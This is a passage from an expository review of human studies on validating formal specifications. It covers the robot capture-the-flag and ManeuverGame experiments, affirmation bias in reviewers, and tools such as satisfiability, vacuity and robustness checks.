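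Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification had a detectable effect on accuracy, and nor did the participant's age. The complexity result is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because every specification in the experiment was short. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex specifications, and suspect that stronger factors hid the effect. Afterwards, participants tended to say they preferred the English text, though it had not helped them answer correctly. They disagreed most about the trees, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest.

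### Affirmation bias

Participants gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones on sound specifications (Cohen's d = 0.82), but significantly more wrong answers than right ones on specifications that allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12). Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

These figures imply that participants correctly classified at most about 40% of the unsound specifications, taken together, because sound and unsound cases were equally common and participants averaged 45% overall while getting more than half of the sound ones right.

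Siu and colleagues call this an *affirmation bias*. They suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, instead of considering all the plans that the specification allowed. Herbert Simon's term for settling on the first acceptable option is *satisficing*. The three specifications from the guard example show where this habit leads:

| Specification | First plan the reader finds | Her answer if she stops there | Correct answer |
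|---|---|---|---|
| B | the detour, which wins | valid | valid |
| A | the detour, which wins | valid | invalid, because the robot can be caught |
| C | none | invalid, because no plan exists | invalid, because no plan exists |

Finding the detour shows that A permits at least one plan, which rules out only the "no plan" answer. To choose between the other two answers, the reader has to look for a plan that loses.

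This explanation fits the team's finding that the error rate was particularly high for unsound specifications that allowed a loss. If participants had just tended to say yes, they would have done equally badly on both kinds of unsound specification. But the explanation can't account for all the errors. Someone who always stopped at the first winning plan but made no other mistakes would get all the sound cases and all the "no plan" cases right, and so score above 50%. The participants scored 45%, so they must also have misread some formulas or failed to find plans that existed.

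The team mentions other possible causes. Peter Wason's experiments in the 1950s showed that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones. People also tend to avoid mental effort and to prefer the status quo, which for a reviewer may be the specification in front of them. The experiment recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so it cannot separate these causes.

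### The LTL answers, reanalysed

Siu and colleagues then looked for the same bias in the LTL surveys by Greenman and colleagues, using the 728 yes-or-no answers to the trace-matching questions. They treated a trace that satisfies the formula as the counterpart of a sound specification, and a trace that violates it as the counterpart of an unsound one.

The LTL participants did much better overall. They gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones in every comparison except the violating traces in the 2022 round, where the difference was not significant. The 2021 students also found violating traces harder. The team concludes that these results parallel the bias in its own experiment.

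The parallel is weaker than it looks. The 2022 round had only 11 students, so a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. The survey's error labels also suggest a rival explanation. Greenman and colleagues could assign 82 trace-matching errors from the surveys to a misconception, and 54 of these came from two misreadings. One was the weak reading of "until", under which blue need never come on. The other was reading a formula as if it began with "eventually", so that "red", which is about the first state only, seems to be satisfied by a trace in which red comes on later.

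Both misreadings loosen the formula, so a person with either one will accept traces that violate it. That person would make most of their mistakes on violating traces even without a general tendency to say yes. Only two of the nine trace questions contained "until", so the difficulty of that one operator could explain much of the pattern. Satisficing cannot be the cause, because there was only one trace to check and no set of plans to search.

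Another part of the survey gives some support to the idea of a bias. Several people translated the formula G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)) as "red blinks forever". They overlooked the traces in which red never comes on, which also satisfy the formula. Greenman and colleagues thought this suggested a kind of confirmation bias, and that people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

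### The same asymmetry among programmers

Better evidence comes from a study of a different kind of specification, the *assertion*, which is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, short functions. Each function came with an assertion, written by a language model, about what must be true of the function's output. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

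The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion kept the repeated element, so for these lists it compared [1] with [1, 1] and raised an error on a correct result. About 92% of the programmers who saw the correct assertion for this function accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it.

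The flaw here is the reverse of the one in the robot game. The incorrect assertions were too strict and rejected some correct outputs, while a specification such as A is too loose. In both studies, though, participants judged a claim about every possible case, which one counterexample was enough to disprove. The programmers also chose between only two answers, so the asymmetry does not depend on the three-answer format that Siu and colleagues used.

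The response times fit the idea that people stop too early. Programmers who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught the error took 123. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. These programmers judged an assertion incorrect 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example on which it failed. In 14 of the 18, they did so to confirm a doubt they already had. So these programmers could use counterexamples, but mostly looked for one only after they suspected an error. Ten people and five functions are too few to show how common this is.

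At the acceptance rates from the main experiment, a programmer's approval is only weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If half of the assertions she reviews are correct, and she accepts 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, then only 59% of those she accepts will be correct.

The bias has not appeared in every experiment. In the 2024 follow-up by Hurley and colleagues, participants chose between two answers instead of three and averaged 65%. Whether a specification was sound did not significantly predict whether they judged it correctly. Each person judged only ten cases, so the experiment could have missed a moderate bias, but it would probably have detected one as strong as the bias in 2023.

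### How far the 2023 result reaches

The most obvious objection to the experiment is that most of the 62 participants were novices, whom a company would presumably not ask to approve a robot's specification. The results only partly resolve this objection. The 13 people who knew formal methods did somewhat better than the rest, but they divided their answers among the three options in much the same way, so there is no sign that training made them more suspicious. However, 13 people is a small group, and the correlation of 0.28 between familiarity with formal methods and performance has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the benefit of familiarity could be anywhere from negligible to considerable.

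Siu and colleagues treat every participant as new to the task. Formal methods researchers seldom check a specification by hand for plans that obey it but still go wrong, and the team wonders whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as auditors, would do better. The experiment was not designed to include such people, so the question is open. Kaufman and colleagues tested programmers and found that neither general experience nor experience writing assertions predicted accuracy.

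Skilled people with plenty of time can also miss flaws, as a recent case from mathematics shows. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into a language that a computer can check. Each translation serves as a specification, because a proof of a mistranslated theorem proves the wrong thing. The team wrote and reviewed the translations by hand, but several later audits with AI models still found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the 50 papers. The reviewers' success rate is unknown because nobody counted the mistakes they had already removed.

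Participants in the robot capture-the-flag game had 30 questions, which may have lowered their scores, since some of the later answers may reflect tiredness more than difficulty with logic. Kaufman and colleagues limited their own study to ten questions because participants in a pilot began to lose attention after that.

The stakes were also low. A wrong answer cost a participant 67 cents, whereas an engineer who approves a bad specification may lose her job or injure somebody. Siu and colleagues note that people generally care more about avoiding losses than making equal gains, so the threat of a penalty might lead to more careful checking, though the researchers did not test this.

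In the grid world, the players in red stood still, time moved in whole steps and the rules of winning fitted in a few sentences. A real robot deals with moving people, noisy sensors and requirements that nobody has managed to write down. If people struggle with the simple version, it is reasonable to expect them to struggle with the complicated one. But the grid world was also harder in one way, because the participants had no experience with it. An engineer who has worked with a delivery robot for years knows how such robots fail, though that knowledge could also mislead her, as familiar subject matter misled Vinter's participants.

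Unlike the participants, she would also have some idea of how many specifications turn out to be sound. If nine out of ten are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the unsound ones. The share of unsound specifications a reviewer catches is therefore more informative than her overall accuracy.

### What a defender of formal specifications can still say

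Every participant judged the robot from its formal specification, since the English text and the decision trees only restated the same formula. Nobody tried to predict the blue team's plans from program code, a neural network or the designers' own prose description, so the results cannot show that formal specifications are harder to validate than those alternatives. A defender of formal specifications can reasonably suspect that a reader given a neural network would do no better than guess.

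She can also object that validation is a severe test of interpretability. Hurley and colleagues accept that it is especially demanding for the reader, who has to foresee every consequence of the specification. A formula that fails this test may still help an engineer see which clause to change after a fault is found, or help two engineers discover that they disagree about what the robot should do. Neither of the Lincoln Laboratory experiments measured these uses.

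Her best argument is that people do not have to read formal specifications unaided. The conditions for winning the game were precise enough that software could have judged all 60 cases, and a tool searching for a losing plan would not have stopped at the first winning one. The argument is weaker where nobody has written down the intent.

People might also do better if they checked a specification in smaller pieces. In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026), 20 students who knew the database language SQL checked whether queries answered the questions they were written for. On the harder task, students who saw the whole query caught the error in two of six attempts. Those who saw it split into parts caught it in five of six, and they did not wrongly reject correct queries. These numbers are tiny, and the method may not carry over to temporal logic. For instance, checking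 specification A clause by clause would miss its fault.

None of these arguments justifies the claim in the 25 papers that a specification is understandable because its meaning is exact. Siu told MIT News that the team did not want people to abandon formal specifications as a way of explaining a system's behavior, but that presenting them and fitting them into people's work needs far more attention. To counter the affirmation bias, the team suggests that a tool could show several specifications and ask which one is sound, instead of asking whether a given one is. A reviewer inclined to say yes would then still have to compare them.

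## Whether working through example behaviours helps

After their 2023 experiment, Siu and colleagues recommended showing people example runs next to a specification to make the formula more concrete. In 2024, Hurley and colleagues tested a more demanding version, in which participants had to draw the example runs themselves before giving a verdict. Drawing roughly doubled the time people took, and the team detected no gain in accuracy.

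### An idea from the classroom

The team calls its method *active learning*, a term from education. The team uses Bonwell and Eison's 1991 definition of teaching in which students do things and think about what they are doing, for instance by writing or discussing. In 2014, Freeman and colleagues pooled 225 studies of science, engineering and mathematics courses and found that active learning improved students' performance and reduced failure rates. Machine learning researchers use the term differently, for methods in which the learner is a program, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026).

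Hurley and colleagues split validation into two steps. The reader first explores some of the behaviours a specification allows, then decides whether all the allowed behaviours match the intent. They hoped that exploring would make people apply and analyse the formula instead of just recalling what its symbols mean.

### ManeuverGame

The team built ManeuverGame, a program in which a participant steers a blue robot around a grid, saves its path and tries again. Blue wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of any of the red players, which never move.

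The specifications were STL formulas with words in place of the logical and temporal symbols. They used "always" and "eventually" but not "until", and gave positions as grid coordinates. If the robot in the guard example starts at X = 0, Y = 0 and the guard stands at X = 6, Y = 1, specification A looks roughly like this in the experiment's style:

EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 12 AND Y = 0) AND ALWAYS from time 0 to time 20 NOT ((X = 6 AND Y ≥ 0 AND Y ≤ 2) OR (Y = 1 AND X ≥ 5 AND X ≤ 7))

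The reader has to work out that the second half describes a cross-shaped zone around the guard. The team used coordinates because a clause such as "distance from hostile > 2" would have revealed the answer. It didn't translate the formulas into full English sentences because earlier studies had found that readers of such sentences fall back on everyday reasoning.

### The procedure

Fifty-five adults completed the experiment. Most came from the 2023 experiment's volunteer pool, and a few answered emails aimed at formal methods experts. After the team corrected self-ratings as in 2023, only seven participants rated above 3 out of 5 for familiarity with formal methods. Participants earned $15 plus $2 for each correct answer.

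After videos, a tutorial and practice questions, each person judged ten pairs of a map and a specification. They answered "valid" if every permitted trajectory would win and "invalid" if some permitted trajectory could lose, and rated their confidence. The team compared three groups:

- The control group (17 people) answered without drawing anything in the program. They had scratch paper, as everyone did, so some may have sketched routes anyway.
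- The unchecked group (18 people) had to draw three winning trajectories that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory that met it before answering "invalid". The program did not tell them whether their trajectories met the specification.
- The checked group (16 people) had the same task, but a monitor rejected any trajectory that broke the specification and gave a hint. After three failed attempts in a row, a participant could give up and guess, and the team scored the guess as wrong.

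Four more people did the unchecked version while thinking aloud, and the team left their answers out of the analysis.

One losing trajectory is a counterexample, so it is enough to rule out "valid", but three winning trajectories are only a small sample. If one in ten of the permitted trajectories lost, three picked at random would all win 73% of the time, and it would take 29 to have a 95% chance of including a losing one. The participants also did not pick at random, because they had to provide winning trajectories to answer "valid".

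### Twice the time for about the same accuracy

| Group | People | Left out for giving up | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 ± 9 |
| Unchecked drawing | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 ± 11 |
| Checked drawing | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 ± 11 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations, and the times exclude people who gave up. Every group was significantly more accurate than chance (50%), but the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Hurley and colleagues consider an accuracy of 60 to 70% unacceptable for most real uses.

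The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The two drawing groups together scored about 4.5 points above the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +15 points, calculated from the published figures. The team would have needed about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

Two decisions may also have hidden part of a benefit. The team decided after the fact who had "given up", mainly by how little time they spent, and excluded 4 of 17 people from the control group but only 4 of 34 from the drawing groups. If the excluded people scored close to chance, removing them raised the control group's average most. Participants in the checked group also gave up on 8 of their 160 questions and got no credit for their guesses. If half of those guesses were right, the scoring rule lowered the group's result by about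 2.5 percentage points. These corrections are small, and even a generous one would leave the drawing groups with more than a quarter of their answers wrong.

Ten questions are also too few to measure any one person's accuracy well. If every participant had the same 65% chance of being right on each question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is what the team observed. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to finding out who does better, and it is unsurprising that neither education nor familiarity with formal methods predicted accuracy. The closest to an effect was in the control group, where people with more experience of science and engineering tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.60), but this did not meet the team's stricter threshold for multiple tests. The link looked weaker in the drawing groups, so drawing may help people with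 less technical background, but the control group had too few such people to test this.

The features of the specifications also explained few of the errors. Seven participants said the wording or syntax confused them, and four of these mentioned nesting, yet neither length nor nesting predicted errors. Only 32% of answers to the hardest question were correct, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something in the question misled people. It contained a NOT, but people did about as well as usual on other questions that contained a NOT and were at most as long and as deeply nested.

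### Errors in the published statistics

Hurley and colleagues misreport the main test of whether the groups differed in accuracy, giving F(2, 42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453. F compares the variation between group averages with the variation inside the groups. An F of 0.0804 would give a p-value of about 0.92, and an F of 0.804 would give about 0.45, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The July 2024 preprint also has 0.0804.

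Correcting the decimal point does not resolve the discrepancy, because the group averages and standard deviations in the results table imply an F of about 0.4 and a p-value of about 0.66. All of these p-values are far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the finding of no significant difference stands.

The participant numbers don't add up either. Excluding the four people who thought aloud and the eight who gave up leaves 43 of the 55. But the 42 in F(2, 42) should be the number of people minus the number of groups. There were three groups, so this implies 45 people. The control group's correlation with science and engineering experience fits the expected 13 people, so the two extra people are probably in the drawing groups. Two people more or less would not change the conclusion.

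### Correct drawings behind wrong answers

The trajectories that people drew are more informative than their scores. In the unchecked group, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification, although people were told to meet it and this was always possible. Some people missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the specification. A few submitted paths too short to mean anything, probably more because they lost patience than because they misread the logic. In the checked group, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 trajectories, or 21%.

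The team expected people who drew trajectories that met the specification to judge it more accurately. This held for sound specifications, where right answers came with such trajectories significantly more often than wrong answers did. For unsound specifications the pattern reversed, and wrong answers came with such trajectories more often (p = 4 × 10^-8).

The result for sound specifications follows largely from the definitions. Someone who wrongly calls a sound specification invalid is supposed to support that answer with a losing trajectory that meets the specification. No such trajectory exists, so any losing trajectory they draw must break the specification.

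Nothing in the definitions forces the result for unsound specifications. Specification A shows how it can come about:

| What the participant draws | Does it meet A? | Does the robot win? | Her answer | Is she right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three detours: one row below the start, two rows below, and three rows above | yes, all three | yes, all three | valid | no |
| Straight along the row at once | no | no, the guard catches it | invalid | yes, for a bad reason |
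| Wait 16 steps, then straight along the row | yes | no, the guard catches it | invalid | yes |

The participant in the first row followed all the instructions. She understood the formula well enough to draw three trajectories that the monitor would accept. Her mistake was to look only for trajectories that confirm the specification. To expose its flaw, she needed to look for one that satisfies the specification but still loses.

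Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing may have focused people on only some of the behaviours the specification allowed. The rule in their study may have encouraged this, because anyone who leaned towards "valid" had to draw three winning examples and was not prompted to look for a losing one. The programmers who thought aloud for Kaufman and colleagues mostly worked through a failing example only once they already suspected an error, and three winning examples are unlikely to make anyone suspicious.

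The participant in the second row gets credit even though A forbids the trajectory she gave as a counterexample. The unchecked program accepted such answers, and the team's result implies that they were common. The unchecked group's 66% accuracy therefore overstates how often its members found a real flaw.

The people who gave wrong answers may not have fully understood the specifications. A cautious route to the goal can satisfy a formula under several readings. Someone who misreads "always" as "at some point" could draw the same three detours, and the monitor would never flag the mistake. The p-value is probably too small, because the analysis seems to treat each answer as independent although each person gave ten. The reversal is large enough that it would probably survive a stricter test, but the evidence that people looked for confirming examples is indirect, because the team saw only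 what they drew and not what they considered and dismissed.

### Imagining a robot that wants to lose

A few participants did look for losing cases. Six of them commented on both ways to lose, which are being caught and failing to reach the goal in time. One pictured a robot trying to get caught. If it couldn't, the participant checked whether it could still arrive too late.

This method finds the flaw in specification A quickly. Someone looking for a way the guard could catch the robot would start at step 21, when A first lets the robot go near him. The square beneath the guard is six moves from the goal, so the robot can step there between steps 21 and 24 and still reach the goal by step 30. The same search finds no losing behaviour under specification B, because B rules out both ways to lose.

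Hurley and colleagues do not report separate scores for these six people, so it is unknown whether they did better than the others. The team thinks training people to look for such cases might help. It also repeats the 2023 suggestion of testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers or forensic accountants.

A simple change to the procedure would test the idea more directly by requiring participants to make several serious attempts to find a losing trajectory before answering "valid". This would give the most work to people who are inclined to approve, and that work could show them they are wrong.

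### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

At first sight, people did much better in 2024 than in 2023. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect that affects the score:

| | Siu and colleagues, 2023 | Hurley and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
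| Levels of nesting | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Did soundness predict accuracy? | yes | no |

A rough adjustment is to measure how far each group got from random guessing towards a perfect score. The 2023 participants covered about 18% of that distance and the 2024 participants 30%. This comparison still favours the 2024 group, because only the 2023 scoring penalised people who gave the wrong reason for calling a specification unsound, and the 2024 averages leave out people who gave up. Drawing cannot explain the higher 2024 score, because the control group drew nothing in the program and still averaged 62%.

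The affirmation bias found in 2023 did not reappear as a significant effect. This may be partly because each person saw few cases, and partly because the drawing rule made "valid" take more work to answer. In the control group, however, both answers took the same effort.

The checked group makes it more puzzling that soundness did not predict accuracy in the pooled data. If the program had required a trajectory that both met the specification and lost, participants in that group could have wrongly rejected a sound specification only by giving up. Nearly all of their errors would then have been approvals of unsound specifications, and soundness would probably have predicted accuracy. The program may instead have checked only whether a trajectory met the specification, leaving participants to decide whether it supported their answer.

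### One session

The classroom studies that inspired the experiment mostly last a semester or more, and students do the activities before they take the exam. Participants in ManeuverGame had one session and did the drawing during the exam. The experiment therefore tests drawing more as a way of checking a specification than as a way of teaching people to check one. A question's position in the sequence did not predict whether participants got it right, so there is no sign that they learned as they went along.

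Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for studies over several sessions. They note that some earlier single-session studies found a benefit from active learning and others found none. They would also like to test people who know the robot's task, since many of their participants were complete novices.

A longer course would have to keep people willing to continue. Fourteen participants described the task as confusing or frustrating, in terms ranging from "a little complicated" to "mind boggling". Eight were in the unchecked group, five in the control group and only one in the checked group. The monitor's feedback did not measurably improve people's answers, but it seems to have made the work more bearable, perhaps because each accepted trajectory showed them that they were making progress.

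The group does not appear to have published a follow-up experiment. It is therefore still unclear whether people can learn to search for losing cases, or whether the team's other proposal, having software find such cases and show them to the reviewer, would work.

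## Software that helps people find flaws in a specification

Hurley and colleagues suggested that software could find losing trajectories and show them to the reviewer. Engineers already have several kinds of program that examine a specification. Most use a *solver*, which takes a formula and either returns a trajectory that satisfies it or proves that none exists. The table shows what a person must supply to each kind of program and the result for specification A, which lets the robot wait and then walk past the guard.

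| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Result for specification A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability check | the formula and the robot's rules of movement | a trajectory that satisfies the formula, or a proof that there is none | reports no fault |
| Realizability check | the same, plus what the guard may do | a strategy that works whatever the guard does, or a proof that there is none | reports no fault |
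| Vacuity check | the formula, usually with a model of the system | parts of the formula that make no difference | reports no fault |
| Simulation | the formula and one trajectory | whether the trajectory satisfies the formula | depends on the trajectory |
| Robustness | the formula and one trajectory | a score for how narrowly the trajectory satisfies or breaks the formula | the waiting plan scores better than the safe detour |
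| Comparison | two formulas | a trajectory that satisfies only one of them | can return the waiting plan if the other formula is B |

### Faults in the formula itself

A satisfiability check catches the flaw in specification C, which requires the robot to travel 12 squares in five steps. The check works only if the solver is given the robot's starting square and its limit of one square per step, along with the formula. Otherwise, the solver can satisfy C by setting "at goal" to true from step 0.

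Running the same check on the negation of a formula exposes the opposite fault. If no trajectory violates a formula, the formula is a tautology, and every system satisfies it. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe an online survey for people who knew temporal logic. One requirement was that at some point in the first 30 seconds a car must go over 100 and stay above it for 20 seconds. The correct formula is F[0,30] G[0,20](speed > 100). A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote this instead:

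F[0,30]((speed > 100) → G[0,20](speed > 100))

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication is true. F requires only one such moment, so the formula is true. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the formula is again true.

The same team had already seen mistakes of this kind in a study of ViSpec, a program that lets people build formulas without writing logic. The user picks an operator such as "always", fills in the time limits and chooses a picture of a signal that behaves as required, and the program produces the formula. In *ViSpec*, Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos (2015) gave 20 students and 10 engineers from industry a 90-second tutorial and asked them to formalise ten requirements for a car. Experts graded each formula from 1 to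 5. The students averaged 4.43 and the engineers 4.76.

A grade of 4 meant that the formula was wrong but that automated debugging tools could help improve it, so a person who got every formula slightly wrong could average 4. No participant wrote formulas by hand, so the study does not show that ViSpec is better than ordinary notation. The time participants spent on a step was unrelated to whether they got it right, which Hoxha and colleagues thought might mean that participants were unaware of their mistakes.

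Dokhanchi and colleagues later ran automatic checks on 87 formulas from the ViSpec study. Five were unsatisfiable or tautologies, including the one the survey respondent had written by hand. Nine had a clause that was redundant because it followed from the others. Five more contained a part that made no difference to the meaning, which is a form of vacuity. The other 68 passed.

Such an alert does not include a correction. One participant formalised the 20-second requirement as F[0,30](speed > 100) ∧ F[0,20](speed > 100). The solver flags the first clause as redundant, because a car that exceeds 100 within 20 seconds has also done so within 30. The actual mistake is that the formula omits the requirement to *stay* above 100. Deleting the redundant clause leaves F[0,20](speed > 100), which passes every check even though a car that reaches 101 for only an instant satisfies it. The 68 formulas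 that passed may include errors like this one. The team ran the checks on finished answers, so the results do not show whether people would have used the alerts to correct their formulas.

A solver that treats "speed > 100" and "speed > 80" as unrelated will consider impossible cases where only the first is true, so it can miss a redundancy. Dokhanchi and colleagues avoid this by splitting the measured values into ranges that do not overlap. Checking one formula took about 11 hours, though the average was far shorter.

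Specification A has none of these faults. The detour satisfies it and the straight route violates it, so it can be satisfied and is not a tautology. A robot that stands still satisfies only the guard clause, and a robot that walks straight along the row satisfies only the goal clause, so neither clause is redundant.

A realizability check is stricter than a satisfiability check because it accounts for things the robot does not control. Suppose the guard could also move one square per step. Specification B would still pass a satisfiability check, since the guard might happen to stay where he is. But he could also walk to the goal in seven steps, before the robot, which needs 12, and stand on it. The robot then could not reach the goal while keeping two moves away from him, so no strategy guarantees B. Realizability checks are good at finding specifications that require too much, but they do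 not help find those that require too little, because requiring less only makes a specification easier to realize.

### Specifications that hold for the wrong reason

The guard in the game never moves, so every robot, even one without brakes, obeys the rule "whenever the guard moves, the robot stops", or G(guard moves → robot stops). Computer scientists say that such a rule holds *vacuously*. A vacuity check looks for this by *mutation*, which means making a small change to the formula and running the verification again. The rule still holds when the tool replaces "robot stops" with "false", so the tool can report that this part makes no difference. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi) describes the general idea as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if they were stronger.

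Vacuity checks can catch some cases of a missing "always", the most common writing error in the LTL surveys. The engineer in the earlier example wrote stop → F halt for a delivery robot that should halt after every stop signal. If no signal can arrive in the model's first state, the tool can replace "F halt" with "false" without changing the result, which reveals the error. If a signal can arrive in that state, the replacement changes the result, so the faulty formula passes the check.

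Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. The two reports may differ because later researchers broadened the definition of vacuity. According to Purandare and Somenzi, the original IBM algorithm covered only a restricted set of properties, and later methods examine formulas in more detail. Later methods may therefore flag more harmless cases. IBM's figure describes hardware in the 1990s and may not apply to robots.

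Some formulas are vacuous whatever the system does. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines these as formulas that a mutation can turn into a simpler formula with the same meaning. The five vacuous formulas from the ViSpec study fit this definition, and a tool can find them before anyone builds a model.

Vacuity matters in testing as well. One ViSpec requirement was that if a car's speed exceeds 100 within 40 seconds, its engine speed must be over 3000 for a set period. A test drive passes if the car never exceeds 100, but it then provides no evidence about the engine. Dokhanchi and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks out such runs, so that engineers do not gain confidence from many tests that never triggered the rule.

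Every part of specification A makes a difference, so a vacuity check passes it too.

### The intent has to be formal already

Better versions of these checks would not find the fault in A. Suppose two owners have the same robot, grid and guard. One wants the robot never to be caught on its way to the goal. The other is running an exercise in which being caught no longer matters after step 20. Specification A is unsound for the first owner and sound for the second. A program that receives only the formula and the model gets the same input from both owners, so it must give them the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them.

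To tell the owners apart, the program also needs the intent as a formula, such as the "until" formula that lets a solver find the waiting plan. But an owner who has already written her intent in a form that a solver can read could have given it to the planner as the specification and would not have needed A.

One exception to this argument is that a tool can usefully compare the requirement for a whole system with the specifications for its parts, if engineers have formalised both. Large systems need these separate specifications, and they differ from the overall requirement. In Jackson and Zave's turnstile example, the customer cares about who enters the zoo, but the software can only lock a barrier.

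The other exception is that a person may be able to formalise part of the intent. The owner in the guard example might write down only that the robot must never come within one move of the guard. Checking A against that one property is enough to expose its flaw, and she can do this without settling every other question about the mission. The method works because she has stated the same wish twice and is unlikely to make the same mistake both times. It fails when she is wrong about the world. If she does not know about a second guard around the corner, she will leave him out of both formulas.

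### Counterexample explanations at Bosch

When a system breaks its specification, a model checker returns a counterexample, but engineers often find it hard to read. In *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results*, Horak, Coenen and colleagues describe a small program that shares one resource between two processes, for which the checker printed 140 lines. They built a viewer that highlights the values responsible for the failure, and six participants gave positive feedback. Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues (2021) built *Oeritte*, which traces a wrong output back through a diagram of the system, and applied it to a safety control system for a nuclear power plant.

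The most detailed evidence on whether such explanations help comes from the car-parts maker Bosch. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues first surveyed 41 of the company's engineers for *A user study for evaluation of formal verification results and their explanation* (2023). Of the 30 who had an opinion, 24 found it hard to check whether the requirements for a system's parts are consistent with the requirement for the whole. Even so, 35 of the 41 thought formal verification would at least probably make systems safer.

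Thirteen engineers who knew some formal methods then took part in an experiment in which each analysed a faulty airbag design using a model checker's raw output. The whole design had to fire the airbag when any of four sensors detected a collision. One part had to turn the sensor signals into a collision message, and another had to fire the airbag on receiving it. The engineers had to work out why the specifications of the parts did not guarantee the requirement for the whole design.

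After watching a video about the explanation tool, the same engineers used it to analyse a faulty power steering system. The tool listed the faulty specifications and the components they belonged to, marked the wrong values in the counterexample and described the expected behaviour.

| Engineers out of 13 who | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
|---|---|---|
| found the result easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
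| agreed that it made them confident they understood the fault | 6 | 13 |
| identified all the faulty components | 8 | 10 |
| identified all the faulty specifications | 4 | 9 |
| gave the correct reason for the fault | 4 | 11 |
| proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

The first two rows show how comfortable the engineers felt, and the other four show what they understood. Both improved, but not equally. With the explanation, all 13 felt more confident that they understood the fault, but four missed some of the faulty specifications and four did not propose a correct fix.

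The experiment had no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. But the second task was harder (seven engineers rated the power steering system as difficult, compared with at most two for the airbag), so the true benefit of the explanation could be larger than the table suggests. The group was small, and the rise from four to nine of the 13 participants is not quite statistically significant even if nobody did worse the second time (p = 0.06, calculated from the published counts). The question about faulty specifications was also partly a reading test, because the tool listed them and the raw output highlighted them.

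The reasons and fixes are better evidence of understanding, and they suggest that a good explanation helps an engineer see why a formal check failed. In this experiment, though, the requirement for the whole system stood in for the intent, and somebody had already formalised it. One safety engineer in the survey pointed out that writing correct specifications is the harder part, and that without them there is "no benefit from making your (flawed) specification consistent". The counterexamples also showed parts that met their own specifications while the whole system broke its formal requirement, whereas someone validating A needs to see a robot that meets the specification and still gets caught.

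### Asking a person about one run at a time

When the intended behavior has not been formally stated, a tool can still show example runs to someone who knows what was intended. The robot's owner may be unable to write a temporal logic formula, but if she sees the robot stop beneath the guard, she knows it has been caught. The difficulty is choosing which runs to show her.

In simulation, the user usually chooses the run and learns whether it satisfies the formula. The monitor in ManeuverGame worked this way, and the people who had it were not measurably more accurate than those without it. A solver can find a run itself, but if the user asks only for one that satisfies A, it may return the safe detour.

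Robustness offers a way to look for borderline cases. The score ρ of a trajectory at time t follows these rules, where x is a measured quantity and c is a threshold:

- ρ(x ≥ c, t) = x(t) − c
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the lowest value of ρ(φ, s) for s from t+a to t+b
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the highest value of ρ(φ, s) for s from t+a to t+b

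"Or" takes the larger of two scores, and "until" combines highest and lowest values. A trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. Showing the owner trajectories with scores near zero, which are close to the boundary, lets her judge whether the boundary is in the right place.

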